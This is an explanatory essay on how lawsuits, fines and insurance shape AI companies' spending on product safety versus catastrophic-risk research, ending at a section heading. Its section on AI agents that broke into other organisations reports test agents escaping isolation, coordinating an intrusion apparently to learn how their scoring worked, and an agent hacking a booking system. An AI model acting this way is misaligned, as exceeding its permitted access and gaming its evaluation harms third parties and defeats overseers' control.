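# Does legal liability push AI companies toward product safety and away from catastrophic-risk research?

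## The question and the terms it depends on

Legal liability is an obligation to pay for a harm one has caused or a duty one has broken. An AI company that expects lawsuits, fines or higher insurance premiums has a financial reason to prevent whatever would lead to them. This incentive may be weaker for catastrophes, because a victim can easily sue over a small injury traceable to one company, while a rare disaster may never produce a claim that anyone can collect. Liability could therefore improve everyday product safety and leave catastrophic-risk research underfunded. A stronger concern is that it draws money and people away from that research.

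In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss a defamation suit against Google by Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator. He alleges that Google's AI invented a criminal record for him, among other falsehoods, and gave false statements about him to about 2.8 million users. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026), Google does not contend that the statements are true, but it disputes the number of users, which came from the AI itself. The ruling means only that Starbuck has a claim if he can prove his facts. Still, the case has what a lawsuit needs: a named victim, the text of the statements, and a defendant with the money to pay.

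In the other case, which is hypothetical, a company's system helps terrorists build a biological weapon. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, raises this possibility in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He points out that the damages would bankrupt the company, if courts still functioned well enough to award them. The owners can lose no more than the company, so any harm beyond what bankrupts it costs them nothing extra. Economists call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, and the damages it cannot pay do not deter it.

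### What a company can be made to pay

Liability pressure is the expected cost to a company of lawsuits, regulatory fines and insurance premiums tied to harm or to breaches of safety duties. The expected cost is the probability of having to pay multiplied by the amount. Even a very large harm adds little to it if the company is very unlikely to have to pay or if the payment is capped at a low amount.

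Lawsuits lead to damages, mostly under tort law, which lets people recover for wrongs done to them without needing a contract. Compensatory damages repay the victim's loss. Punitive damages are added to punish and deter, and American courts have long reserved them for defendants who acted with malice or recklessness. Weil thinks plaintiffs could seldom prove either in a case about AI.

Fines go to the state, and a regulator can seek one for a broken duty even if nobody was harmed. They can also be very small relative to the damage an incident causes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large AI companies to report the risks of their systems and the safeguards they use. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the act limits penalties to $1 million, even for an incident that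 kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

Insurance premiums turn an uncertain future loss into a regular bill. If an insurer can observe how careful companies are and charges careful ones less, companies have a reason to take care now. But people also take less care when someone else bears the loss, an effect economists call moral hazard. Whether an insurance policy makes the world safer depends on which effect is larger, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can measure most AI risks well enough to reward care.

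How much of the harm a company must pay for also depends on the standard the court applies. Under negligence, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, which courts interpret narrowly. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) gives the example of an SUV that hits a pedestrian. Courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts in AI cases to ask whether the company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all. This makes negligence hard to prove. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's longer law-review article, stresses that the injured person must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that "don't build it" does not count.

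Under strict liability, someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger pays for the resulting injuries, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes treating the most advanced AI development in much the same way.

A company liable only for negligence can stop at the methods everybody already uses, since no court will fault it for lacking a technique that nobody has invented. A strictly liable company saves money whenever it finds a new way to prevent a harm it would otherwise have to pay for. Weil therefore argues that only strict liability rewards the search for new precautions. If he is right, negligence liability gives companies little legal reason to do safety research of any sort, whether on product harms or on catastrophes.

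### Whose harm, and how large

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) sorts accidents by who suffers them and by how large and frequent they are. Trout works in the AI insurance business, at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but the table below does not depend on his view of insurance. The AI examples in it are his.

| | The victim is a customer ("product accident") | The victim is a third party ("non-product accident") |
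|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A consumer follows faulty advice from an AI model and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces a third party's copyrighted material |
| Large and rare | One firm uses another firm's AI coding agent, which introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone catches it and shuts it down |

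Trout uses "large" to mean more than $100 million of harm that arrives suddenly. He leaves out small, rare accidents because they matter least, and frequent disasters because he thinks firms would hurry to prevent those anyway. He also excludes deliberate attacks and misuse, so his table doesn't cover the terrorists' weapon. Catastrophic risk, by contrast, includes misuse. It is the chance of a rare and very large harm, such as mass casualties, a wide infrastructure failure or loss of control over an AI system.

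A loss at the $100 million threshold would be tiny for Alphabet, Google's parent, whose assets Trout counts in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but a small start-up might not survive it. The bottom row thus mixes disasters that a court could make a company pay for in full with disasters that no company could pay for. Arguments about whether liability "works" for catastrophes often go wrong by applying claims about one group to the other.

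The columns matter because customers can protect themselves in ways bystanders cannot. As Weil notes, dissatisfied users can switch to a competitor or stop using the product, whereas third parties have no such leverage over the company that harmed them. Trout reaches a similar view from the economic literature on accidents, which is that liability adds less incentive to prevent product accidents because the market already provides some. His example is hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots produce. Any company that cured them would win customers, so it would want to do so even without the threat of lawsuits.

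Product harm means a frequent, traceable injury from ordinary use of an AI product, whether to its user or to someone else. It covers the whole top row, so it is wider than Trout's "product accident". Defamation shows why the wider term is useful. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl admitted that he had not believed it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v OpenAI LLC* (2025). Walters sued and lost. In Trout's table he would count as the victim of a non-product accident, although the harm came from ordinary use of a consumer product.

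The wider term has a drawback, since it groups people the market partly protects with people it barely protects. Walters could not make the accusation go away by choosing a different chatbot, so a lawsuit matters more to someone in his position than to a user, who can switch.

### Two market failures

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, gives two reasons why companies would do too little about any of this if left alone, and much of the argument depends on distinguishing them.

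One term is the risk that a company imposes on others. Developers and their customers get most of the benefit of more capable AI, while people who had no say bear most of the risk. Economists call this an externality, and liability is a natural remedy because it makes whoever made the decision pay for the harm. It works less well when nobody can trace the harm to its source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Weil himself doubts that election interference using AI would ever lead to a liability claim.

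The other reason concerns safety research itself. A research finding is close to what economists call a public good, because many companies can use it at once and it is hard to keep others from using it. Part of the benefit of one company's research therefore goes to others who did not pay for it (a spillover), so private buyers pay for less research than everyone together would want. Liability does not fix this, because it makes a company pay for the harm it causes but does not reward it for the harm its research prevents elsewhere. Weil proposes prizes, other public subsidies and private philanthropy as remedies.

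Weil writes in his later essay that liability would, among other things, lead companies to spend more on alignment research (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and interpretability research (understanding their inner workings). This is consistent with his earlier position, because a company facing large enough liability costs will fund research that lowers its own costs but has no reason to consider how much that research would save its rivals.

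*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a related gap in the AI supply chain, using an economic model of one company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build on it. The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the supplier may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of what it adds. The result is theoretical and concerns toxicity, malicious use and misinformation, so it supports the worry about underinvestment in catastrophic-risk research only by analogy. The analogy is fair, though, because the supplier is also the company best placed to change how the language model behaves.

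### The argument in five steps

The case that liability favours product safety over research on catastrophes comes in five steps.

1. Courts, regulators and insurers charge AI companies mainly for product harms.
2. A catastrophe adds little to a company's expected legal cost, because it is unlikely and because a company cannot pay out more than it has.
3. Companies put their safety effort where the charges fall.
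4. Effort spent on product harms does little to reduce catastrophic risk.
5. Companies would underfund catastrophic-risk research even if they had to pay for the whole of the risk they create, because so much of its benefit goes to others.

Each of these steps can be disputed. On the second, Trout expected companies' limited assets to be the main problem but concluded that other distortions matter more for the biggest developers. A rival explanation for the third is that customers, rather than courts, pull effort towards product safety. On the fourth, Weil concedes that the cheapest ways of preventing ordinary harms that companies can pay for might not reduce catastrophic risk by a similar amount, but he sees no strong reason to expect such a gap. His scheme relies on warning shots, which are limited accidents that a company can pay for and that reveal a risk of something much larger. He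 accepts that it would work badly if such accidents were rare.

The underprovision claim is that liability leaves catastrophic-risk research below the level society would want. The diversion claim, which is stronger, is that liability for product harms reduces the catastrophic-risk research a company would otherwise do.

Suppose a company has twenty people working on catastrophic risk, and society would be better off if it had a hundred. After being sued over false statements, the company hires fifty more people to make its chatbot accurate. If the original twenty stay where they are, the underprovision claim holds but the diversion claim fails, because the lawsuits have not reduced the research. If the company moves five of the twenty to the accuracy team and does not replace them, both claims hold.

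The fifth step alone is enough to support the underprovision claim, provided that governments and donors do not fill the gap. A second argument does not need the fifth step. If catastrophes add little to expected legal costs, and work on product harms does little to reduce catastrophic risk, then companies have too little legal reason to do catastrophic-risk research and do not do it as a by-product of product-safety work. Neither argument requires showing that lawsuits have changed how a company spends its money.

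The diversion claim requires all of the first four steps, with a stronger version of the third. The ordinary version of that step allows companies to respond to liability for product harms by adding staff, but the diversion claim requires them to take effort away from catastrophic-risk research. This is most plausible where the two kinds of work compete for scarce resources, such as experienced researchers or computing power. The fifth step does not support the claim, because spillovers would reduce catastrophic-risk research whether or not anyone sued over a chatbot.

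The claim also depends on what would have happened otherwise, so the right comparison is with a company that has the same customers and rivals but no liability for product harms. Trout's account of hallucinations makes it hard to show that liability changes how a company spends its money. A company that spends ten times as much on accuracy as on catastrophic risk may be giving its customers what they pay for, and it might spend much the same way without defamation suits.

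## What AI companies have been sued and fined for

The record to late 2026 only partly supports the argument's first step, that AI companies pay mainly for product harms. The most common lawsuits over AI, and the most expensive so far, concern copyright, which has little to do with safety of any kind.

The consulting firm J.S. Held had counted 468 AI disputes by 30 September 2026, with intellectual property as the largest group (J.S. Held, 2026). Plaintiffs had brought 115 of those cases since January. The firm's earlier release, *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026), reported 73 new cases in 2026 by the end of June, 86% of the total for all of 2025. It put copyright and similar claims at more than half of all AI litigation.

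J.S. Held's count is a rough guide to the pressure on AI developers because it includes suits against organisations that only use AI, and even suits over AI laws, such as the challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to a Colorado statute. Information is Beautiful's narrower tally, *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026), lists over 100 suits against AI companies as of June 2026, again mostly about copyright. Any such tally also counts one person's complaint the same as a class action for hundreds of thousands of people, so the sums matter more than the number of cases.

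### Copyright

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors. It is the largest copyright settlement in American history, according to Mondaq's *AI Litigation Roundup*. The settlement covers about 500,000 works at roughly $3,000 each. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. About 350 authors opted out, a few of them to sue on their own.

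Anthropic's payment was for how it obtained books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, the exception in American law that allows some copying without permission, but that downloading and keeping pirated copies was a separate wrong. An author therefore had to show that Anthropic had taken a pirated copy of a book whose rights the author held, and did not have to show that Claude had harmed anyone. On the judge's reasoning, Anthropic could have avoided the payment by buying the books. Making Claude more accurate or better aligned would not have reduced the payment.

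Other copyright suits do concern what AI products do. Disney is suing the image generator Midjourney over the pictures it produces, and reproducing someone else's protected work is one of Trout's examples of a small, frequent accident. *The New York Times* is still suing OpenAI and Microsoft. In August 2026 the court dismissed two of its claims but left others in place, including direct infringement. When Mondaq surveyed the cases, no federal appeals court had ruled on whether training is fair use. The record labels have settled with the music generators Suno and Udio in deals that include licences. A company can settle this kind of claim by paying the rights holders.

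Shareholder suits have even less to do with safety. The D&O Diary, a blog on corporate liability, counted 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025 and 24 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026). Investors in these cases typically allege that a company exaggerated its AI or hid its spending.

### False statements about real people

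Defamation fits the argument better, although few victims of a false statement sue. *Defamation in the AI Age*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, found only a handful of reported cases. A claimant generally has to show that the company's system made a false and damaging statement of fact to somebody else, and that the company was at fault. A private person usually has to prove carelessness, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the company's knowledge counts, not the model's.

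Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT falsely linked to embezzlement, lost his defamation suit against OpenAI on 19 May 2025 for three independent reasons. First, Judge Tracie Cason held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because ChatGPT warns that it makes mistakes. Second, Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was careless, and the judge thought that the company's "great lengths" to reduce hallucinations ruled out actual malice. Third, he admitted that the statement had not harmed him. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the court rejected the idea that a developer is automatically liable for whatever its model invents.

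The ruling gives a company a legal reason to reduce hallucinations and keep records of that work. It also rewards disclaimers, which cost almost nothing. Mondaq lists both among the facts that now matter in such cases, along with how the company responds to reports of false statements.

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has evidence of financial harm, which Walters lacked. It alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries that appear with search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it. One customer ended a $150,000 contract, citing the summary. The firm put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million in a letter to Google and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a federal judge sent the case back to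 a Minnesota court in January 2026 because Google had asked too late to move it. The judge did not decide the claims themselves.

Others have also sued Google over false statements in its AI Overviews. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, lost a concert after an AI Overview called him a convicted sex offender, and he is suing in Ontario for at least $1.5 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*. James Keene, whose time in prison inspired the television series *Black Bird*, wants at least $250 million because AI Overviews described him as a murderer serving life, according to World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026. A month later, Keene alleged in an amended complaint that the false statements had continued long after he complained to Google, according to Bot Mutiny's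 *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

Keene's earlier complaints help his case, since a company that ignores a specific warning can hardly claim it didn't know. Two Munich publishers also sent Google a formal warning before they sued over summaries that linked them to fraud. The court issued a preliminary injunction on 28 May 2026, treating the summaries as Google's own content. Google had argued that users could check the answers, and the judges replied that needing to do so would make the summaries pointless, according to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*. Google plans to appeal.

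None of these claimants has yet won damages in court. Robby Starbuck settled an earlier case against Meta in August 2025, and another man's $25 million claim against Microsoft went to private arbitration. The pressure on companies thus comes largely from what a jury might award, which could be a large sum for a firm in Wolf River's position.

### Privacy, and who gets the bill

Unlike defamation, a single privacy practice can affect every user at once. On 13 October 2026 a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in California over OpenAI's collection of children's data. Other plaintiffs have sued over website chatbots that record visitors or share their messages with an outside company. Under California's wiretapping law, these cases depend largely on whether everyone in the conversation consented, so the website's own software is the main evidence. J.S. Held reported a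 wave of class actions in the spring of 2026 over the use of people's voices to train AI.

The best comparison for the sums involved is a case against Google that did not concern an AI product. A California jury awarded $425 million to two classes of mobile users whom Google had tracked after telling them it would not. In early 2026 the judge refused to make Google hand over another $2.36 billion in profits, according to Law360's *Judge Denies Google Users' Bid For $2.36B, Won't Decertify Data-Gathering Classes* (2026).

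Plaintiffs in these cases often sue a company that didn't build the model. Mondaq reports that the chatbot-recording suits mainly target businesses that put chatbots on their websites. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes how Air Canada had to honour a discount that its customer-service bot had invented. Sellers of AI software can still be liable, and a federal court has let job applicants sue Workday directly over alleged discrimination by its screening tools. But when the business using the model pays, liability puts less pressure on the developer, the company able to change the model.

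### Deaths and mental distress

A mother sued Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, after her son, who used the service, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed her claims for wrongful death and product liability to proceed, and declined at that stage to treat everything a chatbot produces as protected speech. Since January 2026, Character.AI and Google have settled several suits over harm to users.

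Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. They plead strict product liability and negligence, and later added allegations of intentional misconduct to seek punitive damages. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames Adam's misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In February 2026 California combined roughly a dozen related suits into one proceeding. Four more plaintiffs sued on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the combined proceeding.

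AI companies have less legal protection from liability than social networks had. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. But a chatbot writes its own answers, and courts have rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).

These cases are difficult to classify as product harms. Suicide after a conversation with a chatbot is rare, but a company with a very large number of users can face several such deaths a year. The victim is identifiable, the family has standing to sue, and a log of the conversation usually survives, but the log cannot establish causation. The plaintiffs have to show that the product was defective or the company careless, and that this contributed to a death that may have had many causes.

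The 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, is further from ordinary use of a product. The widow of one victim, Tiru Chabba, alleges that ChatGPT helped the accused gunman and that OpenAI's system either missed the danger or was never designed to recognise it. Chabba and his widow could be harmed this way without being customers. Apart from the number of victims, her complaint would also apply to a company whose model had helped someone build a biological weapon.

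So a harm can be rare or grave and still lead to a lawsuit. The shooting and Wolf River's cancelled contracts both involved an identifiable victim, a record of what the system produced, and a loss the defendant can afford to pay. Courts make companies pay for harms with these three features, which describe the record better than frequency does. Such harms include some grave misuse, but not a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for.

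### State attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had done so in June. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages of text. Many of their claims repeat those that states made against Meta, which settled in August.

The states' main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix list alleged harms including encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, delusions and poor tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state can prove that the company misled the public without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case. State consumer-protection laws also generally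 allow a penalty for each violation, which can add up quickly for a product that so many people use.

The states allege that OpenAI promised a larger share of its computing power to safety research and did not keep the promise. Of all the claims, this one comes closest to charging a company with neglecting such research. But the alleged wrong is breaking the promise, so a rival that had promised nothing would not be liable under this claim, and a cautious lawyer might advise OpenAI to promise less.

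European regulators can fine AI companies without showing that they broke a promise. The EU has begun to enforce its AI Act, which allows fines for companies that fail to tell people they are dealing with an AI or to label AI-generated content, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. These duties also concern everyday product use. The Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply later.

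### AI agents that broke into other organisations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked.

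Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during security tests it had set up incorrectly. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents are the closest yet to a warning shot for loss of control over an AI system. They resemble, on a smaller scale, Trout's example of a model that commits cybercrimes during testing. Responsibility for an agent's actions can ordinarily fall on the developer, the cloud provider, the business that deployed the agent or the user who gave it a task, but these should have been easy legal cases because the developer was testing its own agents.

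The legal response has mostly come from the states. More than a dozen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about Hugging Face, which can be a step towards a case under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime law. The eight suits filed in October cite the incident, and Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Most of the states' complaints use the break-in as further evidence that OpenAI's safety claims were false, and the states are not suing to recover Hugging Face's losses.

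The victim of an intrusion could bring its own claim, but federal hacking law fits an unplanned break-in by an AI agent poorly. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in the summer of 2026 that only a person, not an AI agent, can "access" a computer under that law. Mike Masnick writes in Techdirt that the difficulty is working out which person. The law punishes intentional access, so a developer can argue that nobody intended its agents to go where they went. Masnick dislikes the word "rogue" because the agents were pursuing the goal they had been given by whatever means worked.

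Negligence is the more promising route. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if they see AI as socially useful. A plaintiff would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry has barely settled what careful practice is. Anat Lior of Drexel University is more optimistic about plaintiffs' chances. She says that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the event without examining the software. The same inference seems natural when an AI agent escapes from a test that was supposed to contain it.

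Even a successful claim might be small. The victim of a break-in by AI agents can seek the cost of investigating and repairing it, but that sum reflects the damage done, not what a more capable group of agents might do next time. In a minor case from Australia, a user asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Nobody is likely to sue over a missed class, although safety researchers worry about the same kind of behaviour on a larger scale.

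### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will make it easier for Europeans to get compensation for harm from AI software. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so claimants have to prove only a defect, damage and a causal link between them, and a court can presume some of this where the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

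Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves to support a claim.

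A European family in the Raines' position would have a claim if it could prove that the chatbot was defective and caused the death. Wolf River would not, because it is a company and its loss is financial. The directive leaves defamation and privacy, two of the harms that best fit the argument about product safety, to other laws. It is stricter about injuries to the body and mind, which would include those from a mass-casualty disaster. Unlike the old directive, it doesn't let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products, so the remaining limit is what the producer can pay.

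It would do little about another incident like the one at Hugging Face, because the victim would again be a company and the data would be professional. A manufacturer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service, which could apply to a model that escapes while the developer is still testing it.

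## How much a catastrophe adds to a company's expected legal costs

Even without a legal cap on damages, a company cannot pay out more than it has. This limit affects its incentives through its expected legal costs. Let p be the probability of an accident in a given year, q the probability that a court then holds the company responsible, H the harm, and A the company's assets. A company held responsible pays the smaller of H and A, so its expected legal cost for that year is p × q × min(H, A).

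Expected legal cost per year = p × q × (the smaller of H and A)

The economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses companies whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause. Under strict liability, such a company takes too little care. It also does too much of the dangerous activity, because it would not pay for all the harm if an accident happened. It has less reason to buy liability insurance, because the policy would mostly cover losses that victims would otherwise bear.

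### A worked example

Suppose a company has $500 billion in assets and pays $2 billion a year for product harms. Each year it also has a 0.1% chance of causing a $20 trillion catastrophe, and if it did, there would be a 50% chance that a court would hold it responsible. These numbers are made up, but $20 trillion is a reasonable size for a catastrophe. It is the cost of two million deaths at $10 million each, which is about the value per death that American agencies use when they weigh safety rules.

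The expected harm from the catastrophe is 0.1% of $20 trillion, or $20 billion a year. The company's expected legal cost from it is 0.1% × 50% × $500 billion, or $250 million a year. The expected harm is ten times the $2 billion a year the company pays for product harms, but the expected legal cost is only an eighth of that amount.

Suppose the company can buy two safety programmes, each costing $100 million a year. The first cuts product harms by a tenth, which saves the company $200 million. The second cuts the probability of the catastrophe by a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.09%. That saves society $2 billion a year in expected harm but the company only $25 million, so the company would lose $75 million by paying for it.

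The limit on assets accounts for most of this gap. If courts always held the company responsible, the second programme would save it $50 million, half the programme's price. If the company had unlimited assets and courts held it responsible only half the time, the saving would be $1 billion. A company might also pay for the programme if it thought the catastrophe was more likely, because the saving reaches $100 million at a yearly chance of 0.4%.

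The two programmes do not compete. The company would refuse the second one even if nobody ever sued over a product, because it would lose $75 million on it either way. The example therefore supports the claim that companies do too little catastrophic-risk research, but not the claim that product liability diverts them from it.

Limited assets weaken a company's incentive to contain a catastrophe even more than its incentive to prevent one. Suppose a safeguard could not prevent the disaster but could stop it early, reducing the harm from $20 trillion to $2 trillion. The safeguard would reduce expected harm to society by $18 billion a year, but it would save the company nothing, because the company would lose its $500 billion in assets either way.

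These calculations assume strict liability. Shavell found that negligence works better than strict liability when a company's assets are limited, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts already treated the second programme as part of reasonable care, the company would avoid the whole $250 million by spending $100 million. But this works only for precautions that courts already expect, which was Weil's objection to negligence.

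### Disasters a company could pay for

The table keeps both probabilities and the company's assets as they are and changes only the size of the harm.

| Harm | Expected harm per year | Company's expected legal cost per year | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $0.5 million | 50% |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million | 50% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million | 50% |
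| $500 billion | $500 million | $250 million | 50% |
| $2 trillion | $2 billion | $250 million | 12.5% |
| $20 trillion | $20 billion | $250 million | 1.25% |

For any accident causing up to $500 billion in harm, the company's expected legal cost is half of the harm. It could afford to pay the full amount, but a court might not hold it liable. Harm of $1 billion to $100 billion is still a catastrophe by ordinary standards, and companies have paid sums in this range. BP put its total bill for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill at about $65 billion, and it survived.

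The amounts in the first rows are tiny because the table uses the same 0.1% chance for a $1 billion accident as for a $20 trillion one. Smaller disasters are presumably more common. If the company ran a 2% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm, cutting that risk by a tenth would save it $100 million, enough to fund a safety programme. Liability can therefore give a company a financial reason to fund some catastrophic-risk research, as long as the research prevents disasters that the company could afford to compensate.

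### Evidence from firms with limited assets

Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), looked for signs that American companies had moved dangerous work into firms too small to pay for the harm it caused. They found that between 1967 and 1980, the number of small firms grew faster in industries where workers were more exposed to carcinogens. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20%.

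Other differences between hazardous and safe industries could explain part of that result, which also measures the number of firms, not injuries. Still, AI developers could use the same tactic by leaving risky work to a subsidiary or a start-up with few assets, although courts sometimes make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) makes a cleaner comparison, using Texas state records on oil and gas production and pollution. Wells can contaminate groundwater, and a small driller can go bankrupt instead of cleaning up. In the early 2000s Texas began to require a bond or similar financial guarantee from drillers, which made it harder to escape liability through bankruptcy. Roughly one producer in twenty immediately left the business, most of them small firms with poor environmental records. Small firms that stayed reduced their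 output by a few per cent and polluted much less. The largest fifth of firms, which produce most of the oil, carried on as before.

The rule changed the behaviour only of firms that could not have paid for the damage, as Shavell's theory predicts. This is good evidence that limited assets make small firms careless about ordinary accidents. For the largest AI developers, assets would fall short because of the size of the harm, and a comparable test would need a series of trillion-dollar disasters.

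However, a company that expects an accident to bankrupt it pays for precautions partly with money that the victims would otherwise have collected, a point Trout takes from the economist Randolph Beard. Precautions therefore cost the company less than their full price, and in principle it could even be too careful. Shavell later noted that this effect matters less when accidents are improbable. In the worked example, the victims had only a 0.05% chance of collecting the $100 million, so the discount on precautions is worth about $50,000.

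### What else changes the figure

The 50% chance of being held responsible has to account for every problem of proof. Trout thinks current law is unlikely to make developers pay for much of the harm when AI agents from many companies interact, because it is so hard to tell who caused it. Weil describes an even longer chain of causes, in which a developer publishes a powerful model for anyone to download, competitors catch up, and the leading companies respond by rushing out careless products, one of which does serious damage. Nobody could plausibly sue the first developer, although it raised the risk. But a huge disaster would attract far more investigators than a chatbot's false statement does, so causation might be easier to prove in some cases.

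Courts can also undervalue the harm. Damages for a death in the United States mostly reflect what the survivors lose, such as the dead person's income, and not the value of the life to the person who died. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) considers changing which losses courts compensate when people die. That change would matter for a disaster that killed a few thousand people, but not for the $20 trillion catastrophe, because the company would run out of money either way.

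Weil warns that victims may struggle to enforce a judgment against a developer with little property in the country where the harm happened. Insurance could add to the money available to them, but Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe might cause more damage than the entire insurance industry could cover, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026).

Delay further reduces the cost of a judgment to the company. If the court took ten years to rule and the company discounted future costs at 10% a year, the $250 million would be equivalent to about $96 million today, and the second programme would save the company less than $10 million. Ten years is not unusually long. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in 1989, and the US Supreme Court did not rule on the punitive damages until 2008.

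Managers may care even less about distant costs than this calculation implies. Trout quotes John Downer, who studies catastrophic technologies, as saying that managers stay in their jobs for a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter. This problem should be smaller at founder-controlled companies. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi's commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public.

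A company may also expect the government to rescue it. Governments cannot credibly promise to let an industry fail if the economy or national security depends on it, and Trout thinks AI increasingly fits this description. If the company in the example expected a 50% chance that the state would pay the judgment, its expected cost would halve to $125 million. Less direct help, such as emergency services, relief for the victims, or generous loans and contracts afterwards, would also reduce its expected cost. The size of this effect is uncertain. Trout's brief look at Deepwater Horizon suggested that such help was quite limited, and he points out that a public backlash against the industry would make a rescue less likely.

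The calculations so far have used the true probability of a disaster, but a company acts on its own estimate. In the psychological research that Trout reviews, people tend to either round very small probabilities down to zero or greatly exaggerate them. A board that treats a 0.1% probability of disaster as zero will also estimate the expected legal cost of that disaster as zero. Trout considers overconfidence a particular problem in AI because the industry is young and has many start-ups.

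*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. If courts held companies liable for creating a risk, companies could have to pay before a disaster, while they still had the money. But American courts generally require plaintiffs to show an injury that has happened or is about to happen, which will be difficult here.

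### The wish to survive

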